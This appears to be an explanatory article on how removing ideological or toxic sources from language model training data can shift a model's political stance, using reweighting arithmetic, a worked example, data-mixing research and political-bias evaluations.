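# Substitution effects when filtering ideological content from language model training data

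## What is ideological filtering, and what is a substitution effect?

Ideological filtering means removing text that a developer considers extreme, toxic or politically slanted from the data used to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers filter to make a model less offensive, to keep certain opinions out of its answers, or to satisfy a customer or a government. They often remove political text without meaning to. The text they train the model on is its corpus, and each site, outlet, forum or community that supplies some of it is a source.

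After developers remove a source from the training data, the model still answers questions on the subjects that source discussed, using the text that remains. This can produce a substitution effect, which is a change in the model's opinions, or in its portrayal of some group of people, that happens because other sources have taken over the influence of the removed text.

### How a web corpus becomes a model

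Many developers disclose little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building the institute's open model of the same name.

Building the corpus starts with crawling, in which software visits web pages and saves copies. The Olmo team took 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. The next step is filtering, which uses rules or classifiers to exclude text from the corpus. The team used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages in languages other than English, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive. This reduced the number of documents by 84.6 percent. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4 percent of the original number, before the team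 had scored any for quality.

Mixing determines how much of each kind of text the model will see. The team sorted the surviving web pages into 24 topics, including politics, and added academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, scored each on tasks testing skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and fitted equations to predict the scores from the mixture. They then chose the mixture with the best predicted average score. It greatly raised the share of science and software pages, so the combined share of the other topics fell. The procedure also set the data's political balance, although nobody was deliberately choosing one.

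Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in the corpus. For Olmo 3, the final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). About three quarters of them came from web pages, and 0.04 percent came from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. Two much shorter stages followed, one on selected higher-quality text and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given but does not yet behave like an assistant.

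Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example dialogues, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by rewarding answers that pass a check. For the larger Olmo model, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Developers can later return to next-word training on a chosen set of documents, which is called continued pretraining.

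An assistant's opinion can therefore come from the corpus, from post-training, or from both. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how censors could misuse AI safety methods, compares the points at which a developer can intervene. It rates changes made by filtering the pretraining corpus as "fundamental", changes made in post-training as persistent but shallower, and controls added once the model is running as superficial. Filtering is also the most expensive to revise, since a developer who regrets a filter has to retrain the model.

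### Kinds of filter

The crudest tool is the word blocklist. Ball and Hackemann give the example of developers counting "dirty words" on a page to catch adult sites that their lists of banned addresses have missed. Counting words takes little computation but ignores context, so a page that quotes a slur to condemn it scores the same as a page that uses it in earnest.

A site blocklist filters by web address, so it removes everything a listed site has published, including any pages that nobody would object to. Olmo's developers used one against spam and pornography.

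A trained classifier scores each document based on its text. To build one, a developer collects examples of wanted and unwanted text and trains a small program to tell them apart. Ettinger and colleagues took their wanted examples from sets of instructions and answers, conversations with chatbots, and ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum. Their unwanted examples were a sample of ordinary web text. In practice, their classifier rated text as high quality when it resembled a patient explanation or a helpful chat.

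Downweighting keeps a source but trains the model on it less often. The Olmo team set a separate repetition schedule for each web topic. In one schedule they illustrate, the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages never appear and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Removal is therefore the extreme case of downweighting, and a developer who repeats some pages is in effect downweighting all the others.

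### Why ideological text disappears

Some filtering targets ideology directly. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann, drawing on a 2024 *Financial Times* report, describe how Chinese companies remove "problematic" information from their training data and compile lists of the keywords that mark it. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training. This is press evidence about what companies do, and it does not measure how their models changed as a result.

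Filters probably remove political text more often as a by-product than on purpose. Toxicity filters target rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) lists them as a usual step in preparing a corpus, after quality filtering and deduplication. People who argue about politics online are often rude, so a filter with no political purpose can remove much of the writing of a movement that talks mainly on rowdy forums, while sparing a rival that publishes in magazines. A quality classifier that favours patient explanations could likewise remove angry or slangy posts.

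Text also disappears when its owner or a government withdraws it. *Apertus* (2025) describes an unusually strict rule used for an open model from Swiss public institutions. If a website blocks even one of a list of AI companies' crawlers, the developers delete that site's pages from the corpus, including pages crawled before the block. This reduced English text more than text in other languages. Xu, Turki and colleagues kept the policy for the model's successor (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026). A publisher may block crawlers only to protect its copyright, but its political coverage leaves the corpus with the rest of its pages. State censorship affects more developers, because text that a government has removed from the public web is unavailable to every developer who crawls the web, at home or abroad.

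### Political pressure on developers

In the United States, pressure on developers has come mainly through government purchasing. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which directs agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the neutrality principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that loses a contract for breaking its terms must pay to take the model out of service.

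*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, turned the order into instructions and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies may ask vendors what they did in pretraining and post-training that affects factual accuracy, and for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Neither the order nor the memo requires developers to filter their training data or to list what they removed.

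The Department of Energy put the memo into effect in May 2026 through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The Pentagon followed on October 20 with template contract language (Jon Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, chose softer wording. According to K. Sophie Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), its clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy. The clause also reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

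The difference in wording matters for substitution effects. The executive order is about judgements that developers encode on purpose. If a model leans politically because a profanity filter happened to delete a rowdy forum, no developer intended that lean, but a test of the model's outputs would still detect it. The obvious response for a vendor worried about such a test is to delete more partisan text, but the vendor would have no assurance that the remaining text is neutral.

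### The substitution effect

The term "substitution effect" comes from economics. When the price of butter rises, shoppers buy more margarine, and the substitution effect is the part of that shift caused by the change in relative prices rather than by shoppers' reduced purchasing power. The analogy is loose because nobody chooses what a model relies on after a removal the way shoppers choose margarine. The remaining sources make up a larger share of its training data.

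Suppose a corpus contains two forums where opponents of immigration discuss borders, housing and crime. Members of the harsher forum demand mass expulsions and insult anyone who objects, while members of the milder one want lower yearly quotas and argue mostly about rents and wages. A developer removes the harsher forum and keeps the milder one, along with some newspapers and an encyclopedia. Someone then asks a model trained on the remaining text what opponents of immigration want.

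A model trained on all the data might have described a movement divided between supporters of expulsion and supporters of quotas, but the filtered model describes people who worry about rents. Its answer is fluent and fits a real group of people, but it misdescribes the movement as a whole because it now draws mostly on the milder forum. That forum is a neighbouring source, meaning one close to the removed source in subject, style or political position.

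The deletion may also change the model's own stance, the side it takes on a stated policy question, in a direction that is hard to predict. If the milder forum gains most of the influence the deleted text had, the model may still favour restriction, but in politer language. If the newspapers gain it and they favour immigration, the same deletion may shift the model towards favouring immigration.

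Three other things can look like a substitution effect in a model's outputs. One is loss of knowledge. The filtered model may be unable to explain the harsher forum's slogans or name its founders because they were not in its training data. Ball and Hackemann point out that a model cannot produce information absent from pretraining unless post-training or the user's prompt supplies it. Filtering can also weaken abilities. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Longpre and others in which toxicity filtering left models worse at recognising toxic text. Both kinds of loss can happen without another source taking the place of the filtered text. In a substitution effect, the model produces recognisable content from another source where it might have left a blank, guessed or refused.

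A filter may also remove the wrong text. One aimed at the harsher forum might delete milder posts that contain the same keywords, or posts in which immigrants quote abuse they have received. Losing text that the developer wanted to keep changes how the model represents the debate. A more accurate filter would fix this error but would not prevent substitution, which can occur even when a filter makes no mistakes.

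A model trained on the unfiltered corpus, with both forums and all the newspapers, might also lean one way simply because the corpus does. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) investigates this possibility by comparing the political leaning of open training datasets with the stances of models on eight policy issues. A substitution effect is a difference between two models, so a lean in a filtered model is not evidence against the filter until someone has compared that model with an unfiltered one.

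The natural test is a removal experiment, in which researchers train matched models with and without some text and compare them. This comparison alone does not show where a change came from. Before attributing the talk of rents to the milder forum, an experimenter would want to train another model without either forum and see whether that talk becomes less common.

Researchers have rarely run tests of this kind, and they seldom use the term "substitution effect." Wang and colleagues describe the "marginalization" of dialects and minority identities after toxicity filtering. Ball and Hackemann describe "self-censorship" when Western models, prompted in Simplified Chinese, reflect text shaped by the Chinese government. Both descriptions could cover substitution, lost knowledge, or mistaken removals. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* observes that most work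 on the political opinions of language models has studied their outputs or post-training rather than the corpus.

One recent experiment comes fairly close. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports further training of the same open model, Qwen3-8B, on matched sets of political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers then had each version debate users with assigned political profiles and recorded how often it came to agree with the user. The original model and the Wikipedia version were more receptive to users on the left, while the Grokipedia version was relatively more receptive to users on the right, especially the radical right. Everything else stayed the same, so the difference came from the choice of source. But the researchers chose the replacement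 text, whereas in a real removal the replacement is whatever text the filter leaves behind. They also measured how readily the model agrees with users' opinions, which is not quite the same as measuring the opinions it expresses on its own.

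## What happens to the rest of the training data when one source is removed?

Removing a source raises the share of every source that remains. The increase is usually tiny across the whole corpus, but it can be large on topics the removed source discussed a lot.

### The reweighting formula

Researchers who study training mixtures treat a corpus as a weighted sum of its sources. In the notation of *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026), each source k has a weight w_k, the probability that a training passage comes from it, and the weights add up to 1. If source k is removed, the remaining weights add up to 1 − w_k. Dividing each by that total makes them add up to 1 again, so the weight of any remaining source i rises from w_i to w_i/(1 − w_k).

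*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to set and update the data mixture for the Olmo models, gives a small example. Three sources have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and removing the first leaves the others with 0.33 and 0.67. Both weights grow by a third, so the smaller is still half the larger.

Removing a small source increases the other sources' weights only slightly. If a forum supplies 1 percent of a corpus, removing it multiplies every other weight by 1/0.99, an increase of about 1 percent.

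### Topic share

A model answers questions about immigration mostly from what it learned from text about immigration, so the sources' overall weights in the corpus can be misleading. A better guide is topic share, the fraction of a corpus's text on a topic that comes from one source. Suppose the forum makes up 1 percent of the corpus, immigration makes up 2 percent, and 80 percent of the forum's text is about immigration. The forum's text on immigration is then 0.8 percent of the corpus, or 40 percent of the corpus's text on the topic. Removing the forum raises every other source's topic share by two thirds (a factor of 1/0.6).

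The model trains on hardly any more text from the remaining sources than before. Text about immigration has shrunk from 2 percent of the corpus to about 1.2 percent, and the remaining sources now supply all of it.

In real corpora, a source's share can vary widely by topic. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports a search of CulturaX, an open web corpus with 189.5 million Chinese-language documents, for wording that overlaps with Chinese state media. The search matched 1.64 percent of all the documents, but 24 percent of those that mention plenums, the Communist Party's major policy meetings. These figures only approximate how much of the text comes from state media, because they count documents rather than text and include state wording copied onto other sites. Still, a filter that deleted every match would barely change the size of the corpus but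 would remove nearly a quarter of the documents that mention plenums.

Filters with no political purpose also change what a corpus is about. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and discussion forums, and examined two widely used quality filters. They then copied the proportions of topics and formats that each filter produced, without copying its choice of individual pages. For one filter, which favours educational pages, this kept up to 84 percent of the improvement in test scores, so most of that filter's benefit came from changing the mixture. For the other filter, this worked considerably less well, which suggests that its choice of individual pages mattered more.

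### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for the immigration text in the earlier case of the harsh forum (A), the milder one (B) and the newspapers (C), which here favour immigration. Each source has a stance between −1 and +1, where positive numbers mean support for restriction, treated here as the right-leaning side. A has 40 percent of the text and a stance of +0.9, B has 36 percent and +0.3, and C has 24 percent and −0.6. The average stance, weighted by share of the text, is 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.3 − 0.24 × 0.6, or about +0.32.

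| | A's share | B's share | C's share | Average stance | Average of right-leaning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources kept | 40% | 36% | 24% | +0.32 | +0.62 |
| A removed, its share spread in proportion | 0% | 60% | 40% | −0.06 | +0.30 |
| A removed, B takes all of its share | 0% | 76% | 24% | +0.08 | +0.30 |
| A's weight halved, rest in proportion | 25% | 45% | 30% | +0.18 | +0.51 |

If A's share is spread proportionally across the remaining sources, the average crosses to the pro-immigration side, although the developer has added no pro-immigration text. If B takes the whole share, the average falls but stays on the side of restriction. The change of sign depends on the removed source being as large and extreme as A. Real filtering may have a smaller effect. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* concludes that curation of open corpora appears to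 keep the direction of their political content but change the strength of the stance on some issues.

Halving A's weight has less than half the effect of removing A. The model trains on half as many of A's posts, but the total amount of text on the topic also shrinks, so A's share of that text falls only from 40 to 25 percent. The average moves a little over a third of the way from +0.32 to −0.06.

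The last column of the table matters when a user asks the model to speak for people who want less immigration. In the full corpus, the text on that side comes from both forums and averages +0.62. After A is removed, all of it comes from B and averages +0.3, however much of A's share went to the newspapers. If the model bases its answer on that text, the answer will represent only forum B.

### Diversion share

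The diversion share is the fraction of a removed source's influence that passes to one particular remaining source. Removing A frees up 40 percentage points of the topic. If these are spread proportionally among the remaining sources, B gains 24 points, so the diversion share to B is 60 percent. If B gains all 40, the diversion share is 100 percent. The average changes sign when the diversion share to B is about 77 percent.

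The idea comes from competition economics. The Department of Justice's *Evaluating Competition Among Firms*, part of the US merger guidelines, defines a "diversion ratio" as the fraction of one product's lost sales that goes to a second product. Regulators use it to judge how closely two firms that plan to merge compete.

One way to estimate a diversion ratio is to assume that lost customers spread across the remaining products in proportion to market share. R. Duncan Luce made a similar assumption in choice theory in 1959, proposing that the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The "red bus, blue bus" problem shows where this assumption fails. In a town, half of commuters drive, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus that differs only in colour. If the blue bus stops running, the proportional rule predicts that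 a third of its passengers will switch to the red bus and the rest will drive. In practice, nearly all of them would take the red bus, so the diversion ratio to the red bus would be close to 100 percent.

Economists have found the same problem with real estimates. Vassallo, in *The Use of Proportional Market Shares as Estimates of Diversion Ratios*, uses a model of demand to show that estimates based on market shares can be too high or too low, partly because some customers stop buying altogether and partly because products fall into groups of close substitutes, as the two buses do. Both could happen in a language model. If the model loses knowledge and refuses or guesses, some of A's influence doesn't pass to any other source, and the diversion shares add up to less than 100 percent. B, which resembles A, may also gain more than the proportional rule predicts.

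Deleting A leaves the remaining sources in their old proportions, but a model can still favour B because a prompt narrows down which text is relevant. A neutral question about border policy resembles text from all three sources, while one that uses the vocabulary of the anti-immigration forums resembles B's posts much more than the newspapers. For the second question, B should supply more than 60 percent of what replaces A. The diversion share would then differ from prompt to prompt even for the same removal. This is an inference from how next-word prediction works, as the mixture studies discussed below did not measure diversion shares for opinions.

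Diversion could also depend on the size of the change. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) compares ratios estimated from changes in price, quality and the range of products on sale, and shows how they are related. Slightly downweighting a source in a corpus is like a small price rise, and deleting the source is like withdrawing a product. An experimenter who measured diversion after slightly downweighting A could not assume that the same figure would hold after removing A entirely.

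### Does a model's behaviour follow the weights?

The worked example treats a model's stance as the average stance of its training text. Research on data mixtures partly tests this assumption, but it usually measures loss (how badly a model predicts a sample of text) rather than opinions.

Much of this research aims to find good weights with little compute. DoReMi, by Xie and others, adjusts the weights during a trial run to lower the loss on whichever source the model does worst on, then averages the weights over the run. RegMix, by Liu and others, predicts performance from many small trial models, much as the Olmo team did. Wettig and colleagues used 512 of these models to apply RegMix to their web topics.

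The "data mixing laws" of Ye and others go further and give an equation for the loss on a given kind of text:

loss = c + k × exp(t_1 w_1 + t_2 w_2 + … + t_m w_m)

Here c is a floor that no mixture can get below, k sets the scale, and each t describes how much one source helps or hurts. A helpful source has a negative t, so each extra point of weight closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the floor. The first few points therefore help most, and cutting a source from 1 percent to 0 hurts more than cutting it from 2 percent to 1.

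*Aioli* (2024) tested this curve in six data settings and found that it explained 99.1 percent of the variation in loss on average. Chen and colleagues compared it with several other equations on 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering, and it gave the best overall fit once they had enough trial runs. More training may not undo the effect of a mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a later version of the law in which the mixture changes the lowest loss a model can reach, but not how quickly loss falls as the model or the corpus grows.

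Linear approximations can still be useful. *Aioli* also tested a linear rule for predicting the change in loss from one training step to the next, and the rule explained 94.7 percent of the variation. *Datamodels* (2022) used linear functions to predict a classifier's output from the list of examples in its training set. If a source is downweighted slightly, the effect on loss should therefore be roughly proportional to the change in weight. But extending the same line to full removal would underestimate how much worse the model becomes at predicting the removed text.

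Some effects of changing the training mixture are abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models trained on web pages mixed with invented biographies could recall details such as a person's birthplace. In models with 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 30 percent of the mixture or less, and reached 80 percent when they made up 40 percent. Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20 percent of the mixture, a smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since storing facts from a source is optimal only if it lowers a model's overall loss more than using the same capacity on other text. Larger models begin to learn the biographies at a smaller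 share.

A downweighted source could therefore drop out of a model's memory suddenly instead of fading. Removing a small forum is less likely to push a neighbouring source over such a threshold, because the threshold depends on the neighbour's weight in the whole corpus, which rises by only about 1 percent. It is also unclear how far the result applies to opinions, because thousands of posts may repeat the same argument in different words, whereas a model has to memorise each stranger's birthplace separately.

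Models can also hold conflicting answers without blending them. In *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), four models trained further on pairs of contradictory facts gave the two answers nearly equal probability, for example 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. When one answer is more common, the model tends to rank it first. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems in which some solutions were correct and others followed a consistent false rule. With equal numbers of each, the models showed no clear preference. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the models rated its answer as more likely in 72 percent of comparisons. When it supplied 80 percent, they did so in 90 percent of comparisons.

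If stances behave like this, the average in the worked example describes many sampled answers together, and any single answer may be far from it. After A's removal with proportional spreading, the average is −0.06, but 60 percent of the text comes from B. A model that always gave its most likely answer would match B's stance, at +0.3. Before the removal, it would have matched the stance of A, the largest source, at +0.9. A researcher who recorded only the most likely answer would see the model go from harshly to mildly restrictionist, while one who averaged many answers would see its stance move just past neutral to the opposite side.

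The example also leaves out post-training, which may override what the model learned from the corpus, and generalization between subjects. The stance a model expresses on immigration, for instance, could come partly from text about crime or wages.

### What replaces the missing text

The reweighting formula assumes that the developer removes a source and does nothing else. But developers usually set the number of training tokens in advance, so they replace what they remove. When one category of web page ran out, Wettig and colleagues used every page in it and "up-sample[d] everything else to compensate". When they used a quality filter, they accepted the highest-scoring pages until they reached their token budget. Under that rule, a lower-scoring page replaces each page that a filter excludes.

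Another way to refill the training data is to repeat the remaining text. Chen and colleagues cite research finding that models can train on the same text about four times with little harm, and their method includes a limit on repetition. Tight limits restricted the weight of useful but scarce topics such as software development. Literature gained weight, which they attribute mainly to the shortage of more useful text. Literature is not a close substitute for software pages, so refilling can give a source more influence simply because it is plentiful.

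In the worked example, the outcome could depend on how the developer fills the gap. If the developer repeats B's posts until the immigration text is back to its old size, each post appears about 2.1 times, well within the limit of four, and the average is +0.08, as in the case where B takes everything. Filling the same gap with new text that takes neither side gives an average of −0.04.

A developer might instead recalculate the whole mixture after a removal. Chen and colleagues found that a developer can safely reuse the old proportions when the changed and unchanged sources affect different tasks. When they added computer code, they also had to recalculate the weight of web pages about software, because both sources helped with the same coding tests. If the code were removed, recalculating would probably give those pages more weight. However, their tests did not measure political stance,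 so recalculating the mixture would not correct a political shift.

Some of the removed text may also survive, because a blocklist that names the harsh forum misses posts that people have quoted or reposted on other sites. Removing duplicates does not solve this, because the repost may be the only copy left once the original is gone. If a quarter of A's text survived and the developer did not refill the gap, the average stance in the worked example would be +0.08. That matches the case in which B takes all of A's share, so an experimenter could mistake surviving copies for a strong substitution effect. The experimenter could distinguish the two cases by checking the average stance of the right-leaning text, which would be +0.43 with the copies and +0.3 without them.

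Finally, when a group's own writing is removed, a model may still learn about the group from what other people write. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found signs of this even without deliberate removal. They had four language models, including GPT-4, answer questions as members of 16 demographic groups. Using 3,200 human participants, they compared the models' answers with answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating the group. On a question about life as a member of the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 23 of 24 for a White person. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision,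 it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

Their explanation is that people seldom label their own writing with their identity, so text that names a group is often about the group rather than by it. Prompts with names such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of a label such as "Black man" often brought the answers closer to what members of the group wrote, which supports this explanation. The study used models from 2023 and did not vary their training data, so it does not show what a filter would do. It also found little effect when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic.

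A filter could make second-hand descriptions of a group relatively more common, because it deletes the group's own posts and leaves other people's accounts of them. In the worked example, the newspapers may have run stories about the harsh forum. A model asked what the forum's members believe might then repeat the newspapers' description, which could be cruder than anything the members wrote. This would have the opposite effect to substitution by B, which makes the answer milder. The wording of the prompt probably matters, because naming the forum would lead the model to draw on the newspapers' stories about it, while asking for the case against immigration would lead it to draw on B's posts.

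## How are a model's political opinions measured?

To measure a model's political opinions, researchers either ask it to agree or disagree with set statements, as in a quiz or opinion poll, or have it write freely and grade the text for slant. These methods often give different results for the same model, and the common ones were not designed to detect a substitution effect.

### Quizzes, voting advice and opinion polls

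The best-known quiz is the Political Compass, a website with 62 statements such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". Respondents answer each one on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). To test a model, researchers put each statement into a prompt with an instruction to pick an option, then submit the model's answers to the site. Feng and colleagues used the quiz this way in a 2023 study of training data. The site keeps its scoring formula secret, as Kamal, Prakash and colleagues point out in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025).

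Voting-advice websites, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, offer a more concrete set of statements. Before an election, the parties state their positions on a list of policy proposals, and voters respond to the same list to see which party they match. A model can take the same test, which gives a position on each issue instead of two coordinates. Ceron and colleagues, among others, put each statement to a model in several paraphrases and sample its answers repeatedly. A model that agrees both that the country should admit fewer immigrants and that it should admit more has no stable stance on immigration.

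Opinion polls let researchers compare a model's answers with the public's. OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, the researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to the answers with the shares of a group of people who chose them. Suppose 50 percent of a group call immigration a major problem, 30 percent a minor one and 20 percent no problem, while a model gives these answers probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. To match the model's distribution, 20 percent of the group's answers would have to move one step from "minor" to "major" and 10 percent one step from "no problem" to "minor", a total distance of 0.3 steps. The largest possible distance on a three-answer question is 2 steps, so the similarity is 1 − 0.3/2, or 0.85. A model that always gave the group's most common answer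 would score only 0.65, because it would miss the disagreement within the group.

### Evaluations of free text

OpenAI and Anthropic both grade a model's longer answers. OpenAI argues in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of how people use chatbots and miss slant that appears in emphasis or tone.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures political bias by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. A Claude model grades whether the two responses are even-handed, meaning similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The grader also records how often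 the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. The scores for even-handedness were highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent), followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 (66).

OpenAI tests its models for political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It writes each question in five versions, ranging from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative. A grading model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. It then scores the answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Angry liberal prompts reduced neutrality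 more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show political bias. The figure is low partly because few users ask slanted political questions.

Neither company's main score shows which side a model favours. A model that favours the left and one that favours the right by the same amount can both score 80 percent for even-handedness, so researchers would have to check the individual answers to see which way a filter had moved a model.

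### What current models score

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a June 2026 test in which the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both kinds in 93 percent of its answers and never gave only right-leaning arguments.

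Claude and Grok look much more balanced in Anthropic's test than in the *Post*'s. The *Post* tested newer versions, but the two tests also measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty on request, and still give only the case against when asked whether the death penalty is right. Anthropic's most recent figures are higher still. In a September 2026 system card, a document describing a new model's test results, Anthropic reports an even-handedness score of 98.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The score improved on requests for humorous stories and for persuasion. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent.

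A Swedish test found much less slant than the *Post* did. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes how researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. They classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the parties' positions in that autumn's election. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics and favoured no single party. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender.

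Part of the difference may come from where each country's political centre lies. GPT-5.5 supported single-payer healthcare in the *Post*'s test, which counts as left-wing in the United States but would be unremarkable in Sweden, where taxes already pay for most care. The Decoder also objects to sorting answers into left and right because some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A model could then get a left-leaning score for an accurate answer. This objection applies less to questions of value, such as the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both opposed although most Americans have long supported it.

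### Do the answers mean anything?

A model forced to choose between fixed options can express opinions that disappear when it answers freely. Röttger and colleagues demonstrated this for the Political Compass in 2024. Kamal and colleagues report that models' answers in that study flipped when they had to pick an option, and changed again when the questions were slightly reworded or open-ended.

Two tests from the 2026 US midterm elections show how much a model's answers can still differ between forced choices and ordinary requests for advice. The research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Algorithms+Elections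 Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which 160 people asked their own ChatGPT accounts for voting advice. Only 2 of the 576 answers recommended a candidate outright. The forced wording may not explain the whole difference, because Convovo used OpenAI's developer interface, which OpenAI said does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

The models in Convovo's test also searched the web. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 percent of Grok's answers. Researchers measuring the influence of training data therefore have to turn search off, because otherwise an opinion may come from a page the model just retrieved.

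A prompt's wording can change a model's score even when the format stays the same. Kamal and colleagues gave the Political Compass to four small open models using ten different prompts. They also varied technical settings, such as how randomly a model picks its next word. Those settings barely affected the scores, but the choice of prompt often had a strong effect.

They then fine-tuned the models, training them briefly on small extra datasets. They made eight versions of each model, one with political data and one with neutral data for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. This produced 2,693 completed tests. Fine-tuning on neutral data significantly shifted the social score in 15 of 16 cases, and fine-tuning on political data did so in 13. Each kind of data significantly shifted the economic score in 11 cases. People do not change their politics after reading neutral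 text such as mathematical formulae, so Kamal and colleagues doubt that the test measures political opinions in models.

These counts measure how often scores shifted but not in which direction, so political data might still push a model consistently one way while neutral data shifts it at random. Still, if training on neutral text can shift a Political Compass score, a shift after filtering does not show that the political content of the removed text caused it.

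Researchers usually address the wording problem by asking each question many times in different ways and checking that the answers agree. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that researchers gave 16 leading models the same political test dozens of times, and that changing the order and wording of the questions barely affected the results. Its headline describes the models as left-wing and libertarian. Larger commercial models may simply answer more consistently than the small ones Kamal and colleagues studied, although Kamal and colleagues cite earlier work in which size made little difference. Consistent answers are also limited evidence of a model's opinions, because post-training can teach it to give the same careful answer to every version of a question.

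Grading free text avoids forced choices, but the results depend on the grader. In Anthropic's 2025 checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness on 92 percent of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one response was polite but avoided the task, or in which one side's argument was clearly more persuasive, while Claude marked such pairs down. A study of filtering should therefore use the same grader for every model, and preferably repeat the grading with a second grader.

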